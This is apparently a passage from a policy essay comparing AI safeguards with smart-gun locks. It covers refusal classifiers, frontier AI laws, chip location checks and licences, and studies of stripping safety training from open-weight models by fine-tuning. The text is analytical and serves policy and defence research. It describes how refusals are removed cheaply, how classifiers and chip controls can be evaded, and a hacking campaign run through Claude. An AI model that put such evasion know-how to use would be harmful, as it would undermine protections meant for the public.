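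The courts have not settled the matter. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under a different law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The appeals court in Washington rejected the retaliation claim in the case before it. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably reconsider the ruling (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

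Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Smith & Wesson also lost sales after it agreed to build in restrictions, but it had the White House's support, and its losses came from many gun owners making separate decisions. A single customer, the government, could do this damage to Anthropic because it could also tell other companies whom to buy from. A developer can keep ordinary users fairly happy by reducing false rejections, but that may not satisfy a government that objects to a supplier setting limits at all.

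### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that refusals can do much to stop determined misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe an attacker who wants to trick a company's employees with fraudulent emails. The attacker uses AI to gather personal details from social media, pick targets and write a persuasive message to each. None of these tasks is harmful in itself. The model that writes the emails has no information about whether they are for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker knows how the tasks will be combined.

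They conclude from this that restrictions on the model will either block too many useful requests or fail to stop a capable attacker. Giving the model more information about each user might help it judge intent, but it would also put more personal data at risk. They would rather strengthen defenses in the places where attacks do their damage. Email filters can catch fraudulent messages no matter who wrote them, browsers can block malicious websites, and companies that sell biological materials can screen orders. They also warn that refusals can deprive defenders of tools for finding weaknesses in their systems, while serious attackers train their own models.

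The history of other safeguards gives some support to relying on measures outside the product. Better holsters, body armour and training probably did more than any lock to keep suspects from killing officers with their own guns, and seat-belt laws raised belt use more than the ignition interlock did. But these measures worked alongside the product, and they were not reasons to stop making it safer where doing so had few drawbacks.

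Narayanan and Kapoor's email example is strongest when the model is given only one piece of an attack, but providers sometimes see much more. Zhang and colleagues describe a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored hackers used Claude to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations, with Claude carrying out most of the operation. Anthropic could detect and disrupt the campaign because so much of it ran through its own service. Since June, asking Claude to assess its own conversations has also uncovered large-scale misuse that the company's other methods missed. Attackers who hand more of their work to a hosted model reveal more of the whole attack to its provider, unless they divide the work among several providers.

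The classifier studies also weaken the claim that a restriction must be either too broad or ineffective, at least for weapons. Refusing 0.05 per cent of traffic is a small burden on users, and attackers needed a lot of time to find even one serious bypass. Requests for detailed help with a nerve agent are easier to recognise than requests for a persuasive email, so refusals can work well for nerve agents even if they work badly for persuasion. The warning about defenders is harder to answer. Giving trusted organisations Mythos 5 helps some defenders, but a small hospital's IT department may have to use Fable 5 with the classifiers on.

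Narayanan and Kapoor accept that safety training reduces harmful answers and makes misuse harder for casual wrongdoers, much as a smart gun's lock can stop a child but not an expert.

### What frontier AI laws require

American laws on the most capable AI models mostly require developers to explain their safeguards but let them choose which ones to use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks, report safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

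None of these laws has an availability trigger like New Jersey's, so a developer that invents a better classifier does not force its rivals to adopt one. The laws also set no maximum rate of false rejection or false acceptance. New Jersey's smart gun laws had a similar gap. Legislators could fill it for AI by requiring developers to publish both rates, measured on the same kinds of requests, so that customers could compare products.

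Anthropic wants binding rules on security and evaluation that apply equally to all developers of the most capable models. Unlike Biofire, which opposes mandates, Anthropic has a commercial reason to want them, because a company whose filters annoy customers gains if its competitors must use them too.

Congress is considering stronger measures. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. American gun makers have largely avoided such liability since 2005. Liability for harm would give AI developers a reason to strengthen their safeguards, but they still would not be liable for refusing a researcher's legitimate request, so they might well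 refuse more requests than their users would like.

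## What does the record imply for usage controls built into AI chips?

An AI developer can change the filter on a hosted model overnight, but a chip, like a gun, leaves its maker's possession when it is sold. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large models. The US government has restricted sales of the best ones to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of a bill on chip tracking, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion reached China illegally in 2024.

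Most proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which report or limit a chip's use, are meant to stop chips from being smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and has disappeared by the time anyone asks about them.

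| Mechanism | What it does | Can it stop the chip? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Estimates where the chip is | No | Nvidia offers a tool; researchers have shown a stricter version on its H100 chips |
| Expiring licence | Lets the chip run only while its licence is current | Yes | A design |
| Metering | Counts how much computing the chip has done | Only if combined with a licence | A design, in any form the owner could not alter |
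| Limit on links | Slows the exchange of data between chips | No, but it slows large jobs | Nvidia has sold chips with a fixed limit; adjustable ones are a design |

### How a delay reveals a distance

To verify a chip's location, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip answers with a code that only its built-in secret key could have produced, which proves which chip is replying. The server measures how long the answer took, and because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be. Satellite positioning doesn't work well for this purpose because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

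Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, then

greatest possible distance = *c* × *t* / 2

If a chip's reply reaches the server within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, the distance light covers in 5 milliseconds. For a server in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away at its closest. A server in Hanoi would need a much faster reply to rule out China, because the border is only about 140 kilometres away and light could make that round trip in just over 0.9 milliseconds.

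The estimate is less precise on real networks. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal that spent all 10 milliseconds in fibre would have come from 1,000 kilometres away, not 1,500. Cables also take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its reply. If those delays took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be no more than 600 kilometres away by fibre. But the server can't measure how much of the time went to these delays, so officials who want to be certain have to use the full 1,500 kilometres.

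The Center for AI Safety puts the accuracy of the method at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A signal takes about half a millisecond to travel 50 miles (80 kilometres) and back, so accuracy like that requires a server close to the chip and very little delay. Grunewald's institute estimated that the world would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is roughly the value of 50 to 350 smuggled chips, so cost doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle.

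These errors are easier to tolerate than a fingerprint lock's. A stranger who keeps trying a fingerprint lock may eventually get in, but repeated replies don't help a chip in Shenzhen pass as one in Singapore, because each reply must travel the full distance. An honest operator needs only one fast reply. If congestion makes one reply in ten too slow and the delays are independent, five replies in a row will all be too slow only once in 100,000 times. Congestion can last for hours, so the server would do better to spread its messages over a day or more.

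The method has gaps. It depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could reply in the chip's place. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, and the server would then show only that it had stopped replying. That helps if the buyer is a known company that wants more chips next year, but much less if it was a shell company that has already closed. The check also doesn't identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a Malaysian data centre while every chip there correctly reports that it is in Malaysia, much as the iP1 pistol would fire for anyone close enough to its owner's watch.

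### Licences, meters and links

An expiring licence would go further, because the chip itself would enforce it. The maker would give each chip an identity, a tamper-resistant clock or counter, and a way to check digital signatures. Every few months, a regulator or the maker would sign a new licence for each chip. The chip would check the signature and stop, or run very slowly, once the licence lapsed. The operator could load the licence from a disk, so the chip would not have to be online.

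A smuggled chip would work only until its current licence ran out. With three-month licences, a chip smuggled at a random point in its licence would work for about six more weeks on average. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who once designed chips, wanted rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

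Designers of a licensed chip must decide whether it locks or keeps running when a renewal fails, just as smart gun designers must decide what happens when the battery dies. The chip would have to lock, because otherwise smugglers could ignore the licence. This could be expensive for honest operators. If one renewal in 1,000 failed, the operator of a 10,000-chip cluster could expect ten failures at each renewal, and losing a single chip can interrupt a training run that uses all of them. A two-week grace period could solve this problem by giving the operator time to try again, though it would also give a smuggler two more weeks of use. Gun designers don't have this option, because an owner under attack needs the pistol to work immediately.

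Metering means counting the work a chip does. Cloud companies already measure use for billing, but a regulator would need a count that the chip's owner couldn't alter. A regulator would also learn little from a single chip's count. A chip that sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to do 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run above which California's SB 53 begins to cover a model. Ten thousand such chips could do it in under eight months. To detect a run that large, the regulator would have to add up the counts from all of them and establish that they had worked on the same model. A meter could be combined with a licence that authorised a fixed amount of computing rather than a fixed period.

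Limiting the speed of links between chips would hinder the training of large models, because the chips doing the training have to exchange huge amounts of data. With slow links, each chip still works well alone, but the group performs poorly. In the design usually proposed, chips could communicate at full speed within a small set and only slowly with chips outside it. A hospital could then run its own models on one set, but a company would struggle to combine thousands of sets into a training cluster.

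Nvidia has sold chips with a cruder built-in control. In 2022, American export rules restricted chips with very fast links to other chips, and the company responded by making versions for China with slower links. One of them, the H800, had its links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software it wrote to make better use of the slower links. DeepSeek thus got much of the capability the limit was meant to deny it, without having to remove the limit. The US government had already concluded that slower links were not enough, and had restricted the H800 as well in October 2023.

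### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Congress is close to requiring location checks but not licences. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to locate exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several ways to comply, including periodic inspections at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and messages from a landmark server. The first two would suit data centres with no internet connection.

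The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*). The effort had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). By July, senators planned to add the act and two other bills to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)).

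Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the three bills needed to join the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), published the next day. None of the bills is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

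The other two bills would restrict sales rather than what the chips can do. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and target Chinese companies that remotely use such chips located in other countries. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Together, the two bills would cover some of what a location check misses.

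In the version of the Chip Security Act that Transformer described in 2025, the requirement would begin 180 days after enactment for every maker of the covered chips, even if none of them had a tracking tool on sale. New Jersey's smart gun mandate, by contrast, depended on someone selling the first qualifying product. Critics called the 180-day deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Supporters replied that the necessary key is already inside Nvidia's processors and that a software update might take as little as six months.

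The industry's public doubts about feasibility look weaker than they did. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Gun makers feared that building one smart gun would be taken as evidence that they could make all their guns smart. Nvidia may have had a similar worry, because signs that tracking worked made a mandate easier to pass.

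### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia objected to kill switches and backdoors in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. The company argued that either would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because a single flaw could expose every machine containing the chip. It noted that hospital scanners and air-traffic systems rely on its products. It said good security uses several layers of protection so that one failure can't bring down the whole system.

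Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government dropped the idea after strong opposition. Nvidia also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Some gun buyers feared much the same kind of outside control over smart guns.

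The Center for AI Safety replies that the bill requires none of this. It says the text may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. A location check can't read the owner's data or slow the chip down, and a chip that turned up in the wrong country would keep running. The location data would go to the company, which would tell the government only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

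This answers most of Nvidia's case as it applies to location checks, but not as it applies to Foster's plan for licences. A chip that stops when its licence lapses has something very like a kill switch, even if nobody sends it a signal, because whoever issues the licences can shut it down by not renewing. A regulator could address the complaint about secrecy by publishing the terms, but Nvidia's point about a single flaw would still apply. An attacker who stole the key for signing licences could unlock smuggled chips, and one who blocked renewals could stop a country's data centres.

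Designers could reduce that danger by requiring signatures from two or three separate organisations, keeping long grace periods, and exempting chips in hospitals and other essential services. Each of these measures would also make the controls a little easier for smugglers to evade.

Nvidia rejected supporters' comparison of chip controls to the feature that locates or erases a lost phone, saying that owners choose and control the phone feature, unlike a limit hard-wired into a chip. Nvidia is right about the difference, and it matters for more than security. A phone's owner wants to find a stolen phone, and some chip owners want the same protection. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* mentions reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, tracks its own AI chips to guard against theft. But export controls target the buyer, who may be the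 smuggler. A control that the buyer can switch off is little use against him, and he has engineers and plenty of time to look for a way to disable it.

### The questions from Beijing

Chinese officials took the idea of a remote switch seriously before any American law required even a location check on chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. In its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told the company to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors and to submit supporting documents.

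Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them", Fortune (2025) reported. The Chinese regulator's announcement of the summons offered no evidence of backdoors. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but buyers had reason to be nervous. In 2023 the same regulator had found that the American memory maker Micron failed a security review, and some Chinese companies then had to remove its products.

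The regulator may have had motives besides security. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese ones. A government that wants its companies to buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, benefits from doubts about Nvidia whether or not they are justified.

Even so, the episode resembles what happened to the dealers who planned to sell the Armatix pistol. Buyers were being asked to distrust a product because of what a legislature might later do with it. Nvidia had not endorsed the Chip Security Act, the act did not call for a kill switch, and the H20 had no tracking requirement.

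### A limit on mining

Nvidia had built a use restriction into its own products some years earlier, without any government asking. In early 2021 video gamers could hardly find graphics cards, partly because other people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining meant running calculations at high speed to earn new coins. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. In May it extended the limit to newly made versions of several other cards.

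Many gamers liked the limit's aim, but some doubted Nvidia's motive. At the same time, Nvidia launched separate mining processors that couldn't display games, so miners couldn't resell them to gamers. Buyers who both played and mined had paid for a card that did less than it could. The limit did not end the shortage, and cards kept selling well above their list prices for the rest of the year.

Nvidia's mining limit failed on the first card within weeks because of the company's own mistake. Miners recovered part of the lost speed on later cards during 2021, and by May 2022 they had defeated the limit completely. A group that broke into Nvidia's systems in February 2022 included the limit's removal among its demands. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

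Nvidia's limit is the closest precedent for a control on what a chip computes, and it isn't encouraging. Thousands of people owned the cards, each could profit from removing the limit, and one person's method could help the rest. An owner who removes a smart gun's lock usually gains only convenience. Nvidia's limit did last more than a year in weakened form, and it may have sent some cards to gamers during the worst of the shortage. But the people trying to remove it were hobbyists with relatively little money at stake. A company with smuggled chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars could put far more effort into removing a restriction.

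The comparison with Nvidia's attempt to restrict mining weakens the case for location checks less than the case for licences. Nvidia tried to recognise a particular kind of calculation, and miners had many ways to change how the calculation looked. A location check only has to establish which chip is responding and how fast. Designers of AI chips can also build the protection into the hardware from the start, and spend more on it than a $329 graphics card would justify.

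### Few sellers and few large buyers

Regulators have more power over AI chips than New Jersey had over handguns. Handgun buyers could choose from many makers, but Nvidia has few rivals in advanced chips. Its main rivals are mostly American, so a federal law would bind them too. Exporters also need the Commerce Department's permission to ship the most powerful chips to many countries, and the department can attach conditions to that permission.

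Nvidia has begun to use its own leverage. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia said the tool, introduced in 2025, already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. It estimates location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). The software is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). In Southeast Asia, cloud providers reportedly have to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

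The announcement came the day before Congress began three days of hearings on how Nvidia's best chips had reached China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that Bloomberg considered the announcement a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia's customers are less able to punish it than Smith & Wesson's were, because they are competing for its chips.

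The new requirement still leaves a lot out. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date. Smugglers may have moved more GPUs in 2024 alone than the 100,000 already covered. Use of the tool has also been voluntary until now, and the customers who chose it were probably not the main problem, like the careful gun owners who were most likely to want a smart gun. The requirement will reach cloud companies that didn't volunteer, but it may not cover a distributor in Malaysia that only resells chips and doesn't rent them out.

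### Could Huawei take Nvidia's place?

Foreign buyers who distrust American controls could turn to Huawei, but in 2026 Huawei can't supply nearly enough chips to meet their demand. Industry groups have still warned Congress that tracking would make American companies less competitive, and Transformer raised the possibility of an exodus from American technology.

Huawei built one of China's largest AI data centres in Inner Mongolia. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. If Chinese developers can't get all the computing power they want at home, Huawei has few chips to spare for a cloud company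 in Malaysia or the Gulf.

Huawei's chips are already good enough for some work, though. TechNode (2026), in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, reported DeepSeek's statement that its V4.1 Flash model handles substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Switching to a new chip is easier for answering users' requests than for training a leading model, because each request needs far fewer chips working together. A foreign buyer that mainly wants to run existing models could therefore switch sooner than one that wants to train its own.

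Nvidia has fewer sales left to lose in China itself. Faisal reported that the company had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. American bans, Chinese pressure to buy domestic chips and the argument over backdoors all contributed to the decline, but nobody can say how much each mattered.

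The Center for AI Safety argues that tracking could increase exports. If officials can't tell where chips end up, they may block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common, whereas with tracking they could approve honest buyers there. This is plausible for location checks, which place little burden on buyers. A foreign government is less likely to accept a licence that lets Washington decide every few months whether its data centres can run. It might reasonably choose a slower Huawei chip instead, and it will have that option more often as Huawei becomes able to make more chips.

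### Chips already in use

A rule for new AI chips would leave older ones in use, just as a smart gun mandate would have left older pistols in use. Software such as Fleet Intelligence can add a location check to many chips already in use, but the holder has to install it, and someone with smuggled chips has no reason to. A dependable licence would probably need protections designed into the hardware, so it would apply only to new models.

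New chips replace old ones quickly, however. Suppose makers ship twice as much computing power each year as the year before, and a mandate covers everything they ship from now on. If last year's shipments count as 1 unit, all earlier years together add at most 1 more. The next three years add 2, 4 and 8. After three years, chips from before the mandate would hold about 12 per cent of the world's computing power (2 units of 16), even if none had worn out.

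That average would not hold in a country cut off from new chips. If the AI Overwatch Act and better tracking stopped most shipments to China, the chips already there, all without controls, would remain a much larger share of what its developers had.

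## What does it imply for locking down models anyone can download?

Published weights are the closest match in AI to a gun whose owner wants the lock gone. The holder can alter the whole product in private, and the developer can't recall it and usually doesn't know who has it. A smuggler has to strip the controls from 1,000 AI chips one by one, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals once and then share as many altered copies as people want.

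Copying also makes removing safeguards very cheap per user. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, put the cost of stripping them from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. If removal costs $3,000 and 10,000 people use the result, the cost is 30 cents each. A defence that made removal a hundred times as expensive would raise that to only $30.

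Developers can't simply freeze the weights, because many people download a model in order to change it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that about 21 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, were of versions someone had fine-tuned, and 7 per cent were of versions altered in at least two rounds. A useful safeguard has to survive harmful changes and still allow these ordinary ones. New York's law on convertible pistols sets a simpler requirement, since few lawful owners want to alter the part in question.

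### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can train a model so that its refusals are harder to remove by fine-tuning. To do this, they repeatedly simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights so that the same attack would work less well. Another technique, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal numbers whenever it processes harmful material, so that it can't answer coherently.

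In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well such defences work. They took 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had already hardened. They tried nine kinds of tampering, from fine-tuning on harmless text to training on harmful examples, and ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and attack. From each set of trials, they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This limit matters because a model that agrees to everything is little help to a criminal if it has lost its abilities.

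A separate program scored the answers to forbidden requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (a full and convincing answer). Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. The table ranks the defences roughly by how much they reduced harmful answers, and uses the researchers' names for them.

| Defence | Harm score after deliberate tampering | Loss of general ability |
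|---|---|---|
| TAR, which simulates attacks in training | Worst case 0.76, against 0.88 with no defence | MMLU-Pro score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 |
| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Average still 0.70 or more on Llama models | Score fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breaking | Worst case 0.87, against 0.88 | Almost none |
| Booster, RSN-Tune and SDD | Average within 0.04 of undefended models on two of the three | 0.14 for Booster on one model |

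Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 0.10. CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models doing no better than that, which made them useless for answering such questions. TAR's loss is less severe than it looks, because 8 of the 27 points were lost when the model ignored the required answer format and only the rest came from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

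Some defences did much better against a weak attack, in which Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples) and made only 2 per cent of the examples harmful. With its settings tuned for this attack, Booster, one of these defences, cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Such a defence could help a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals.

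The people who invent these defences tend to overestimate them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers have broken the best ones within several hundred. Armatix was also confident in its pistol's lock before an outsider tested it.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

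Training a model to refuse usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a little more training can make it accessible again. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it that material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon.

They began with a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program searched the training text for these terms and passed any document with at least two of them to a classifier, which checked whether the document was about the unwanted topics. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

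O'Brien and colleagues preferred to discard too much rather than too little. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8.4 per cent of those in the main stage of training. In a shorter final stage, the word list alone removed 9.4 per cent and the two steps together removed 5.0 per cent, so the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the word list flagged. Removing those documents is a false rejection, but it does less harm than refusing a user, because the model can learn most subjects from other text, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests outside the target area.

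The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They measured the models' knowledge with questions that overlap with weapons work but aren't dangerous themselves. The public version of the test was easy to game, because choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46 per cent of the time. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version that never showed the possible answers side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

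The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't affect the filtered models.

Ten thousand steps is still not much work. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Filtering therefore shifts an attacker's main expense from computing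 to training material. But if one well-funded group paid for the material and published its altered model, anyone could use it for free.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. An AI system that can search the web might find such passages itself, although the user could probably have found them too. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the team's defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

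Filtering also doesn't seem to work against bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, and their models were not consistently harder to corrupt. O'Brien and colleagues think the difference is that facts about viruses are precise and appear in a small share of documents, while a tendency to insult people or obey a criminal can come from almost anywhere. A filter might keep a model from learning how to make a virus more infectious, but it would do little to stop the model from writing a fraudulent email.

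The evidence for filtering is more encouraging than the evidence for hardening refusals, but it comes from small models not trained for conversation. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is not enough on its own to make a weapon. The team also ran the attacks on its own defence, and TamperBench covered only models that rely on refusals, so filtering has not had the same outside test. Stephen Casper worked on both studies and is well placed to arrange one.

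### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried a related approach on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting better at breaking into software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. It removed both before publishing the weights but kept ordinary programming tasks.

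Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and compared the two on its own test, in which a model has to exploit real, recently disclosed flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

If the material had not been removed, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over its predecessor. Removing it reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks, but this will hardly hinder an attacker who can choose among several flaws.

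This probably worked much less well than filtering biology for two reasons. First, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it still had whatever K3 had learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Second, breaking into software depends largely on programming ability, the skill Moonshot most wanted to keep. A developer can remove virology papers and still sell a coding assistant, but removing everything that helps a hacker would ruin the product.

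Moonshot defends the release by comparing it with what people can already use. It wants its open models to stay behind the best hosted ones in hacking ability, and says K3.1 Pro is behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. By its own count, DeepSeek's downloadable V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. The cuts therefore moved K3.1 Pro from about five points above V4.1-Flash to about five points below it. On this measure, releasing K3.1 Pro gave attackers little they couldn't already download.

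The smart gun comparison is weaker for hosted models, because their developers can block requests and close accounts. British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so nobody needed to remove its refusals to get that help. Moonshot did publish results with and without its safeguard, which few developers have done. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered their training data, but none explained exactly what it had removed or how well the filter worked.

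### Why companies choose open models

American companies have good commercial reasons to use open models, including Chinese ones. The chairmen of two House committees investigated the practice from April 2026 and published their findings on 20 November. They concluded that both startups and large companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

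Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, and an assistant built on them handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba therefore has no account or subscription to cancel, which is part of the attraction for Airbnb and also why Alibaba couldn't enforce a restriction if it wanted to.

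Smart gun buyers had to pay extra for a restriction, but with AI, the products whose restrictions are easiest to remove are often the cheaper ones. A company may choose an open model purely to save money, and so give up the filters and monitoring that come with a hosted model.

Nobody knows exactly how many people use open models. A bank may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while automated software may download the same small model thousands of times and never use it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, acknowledges both problems but finds that other usage data show the same trends as the download counts.

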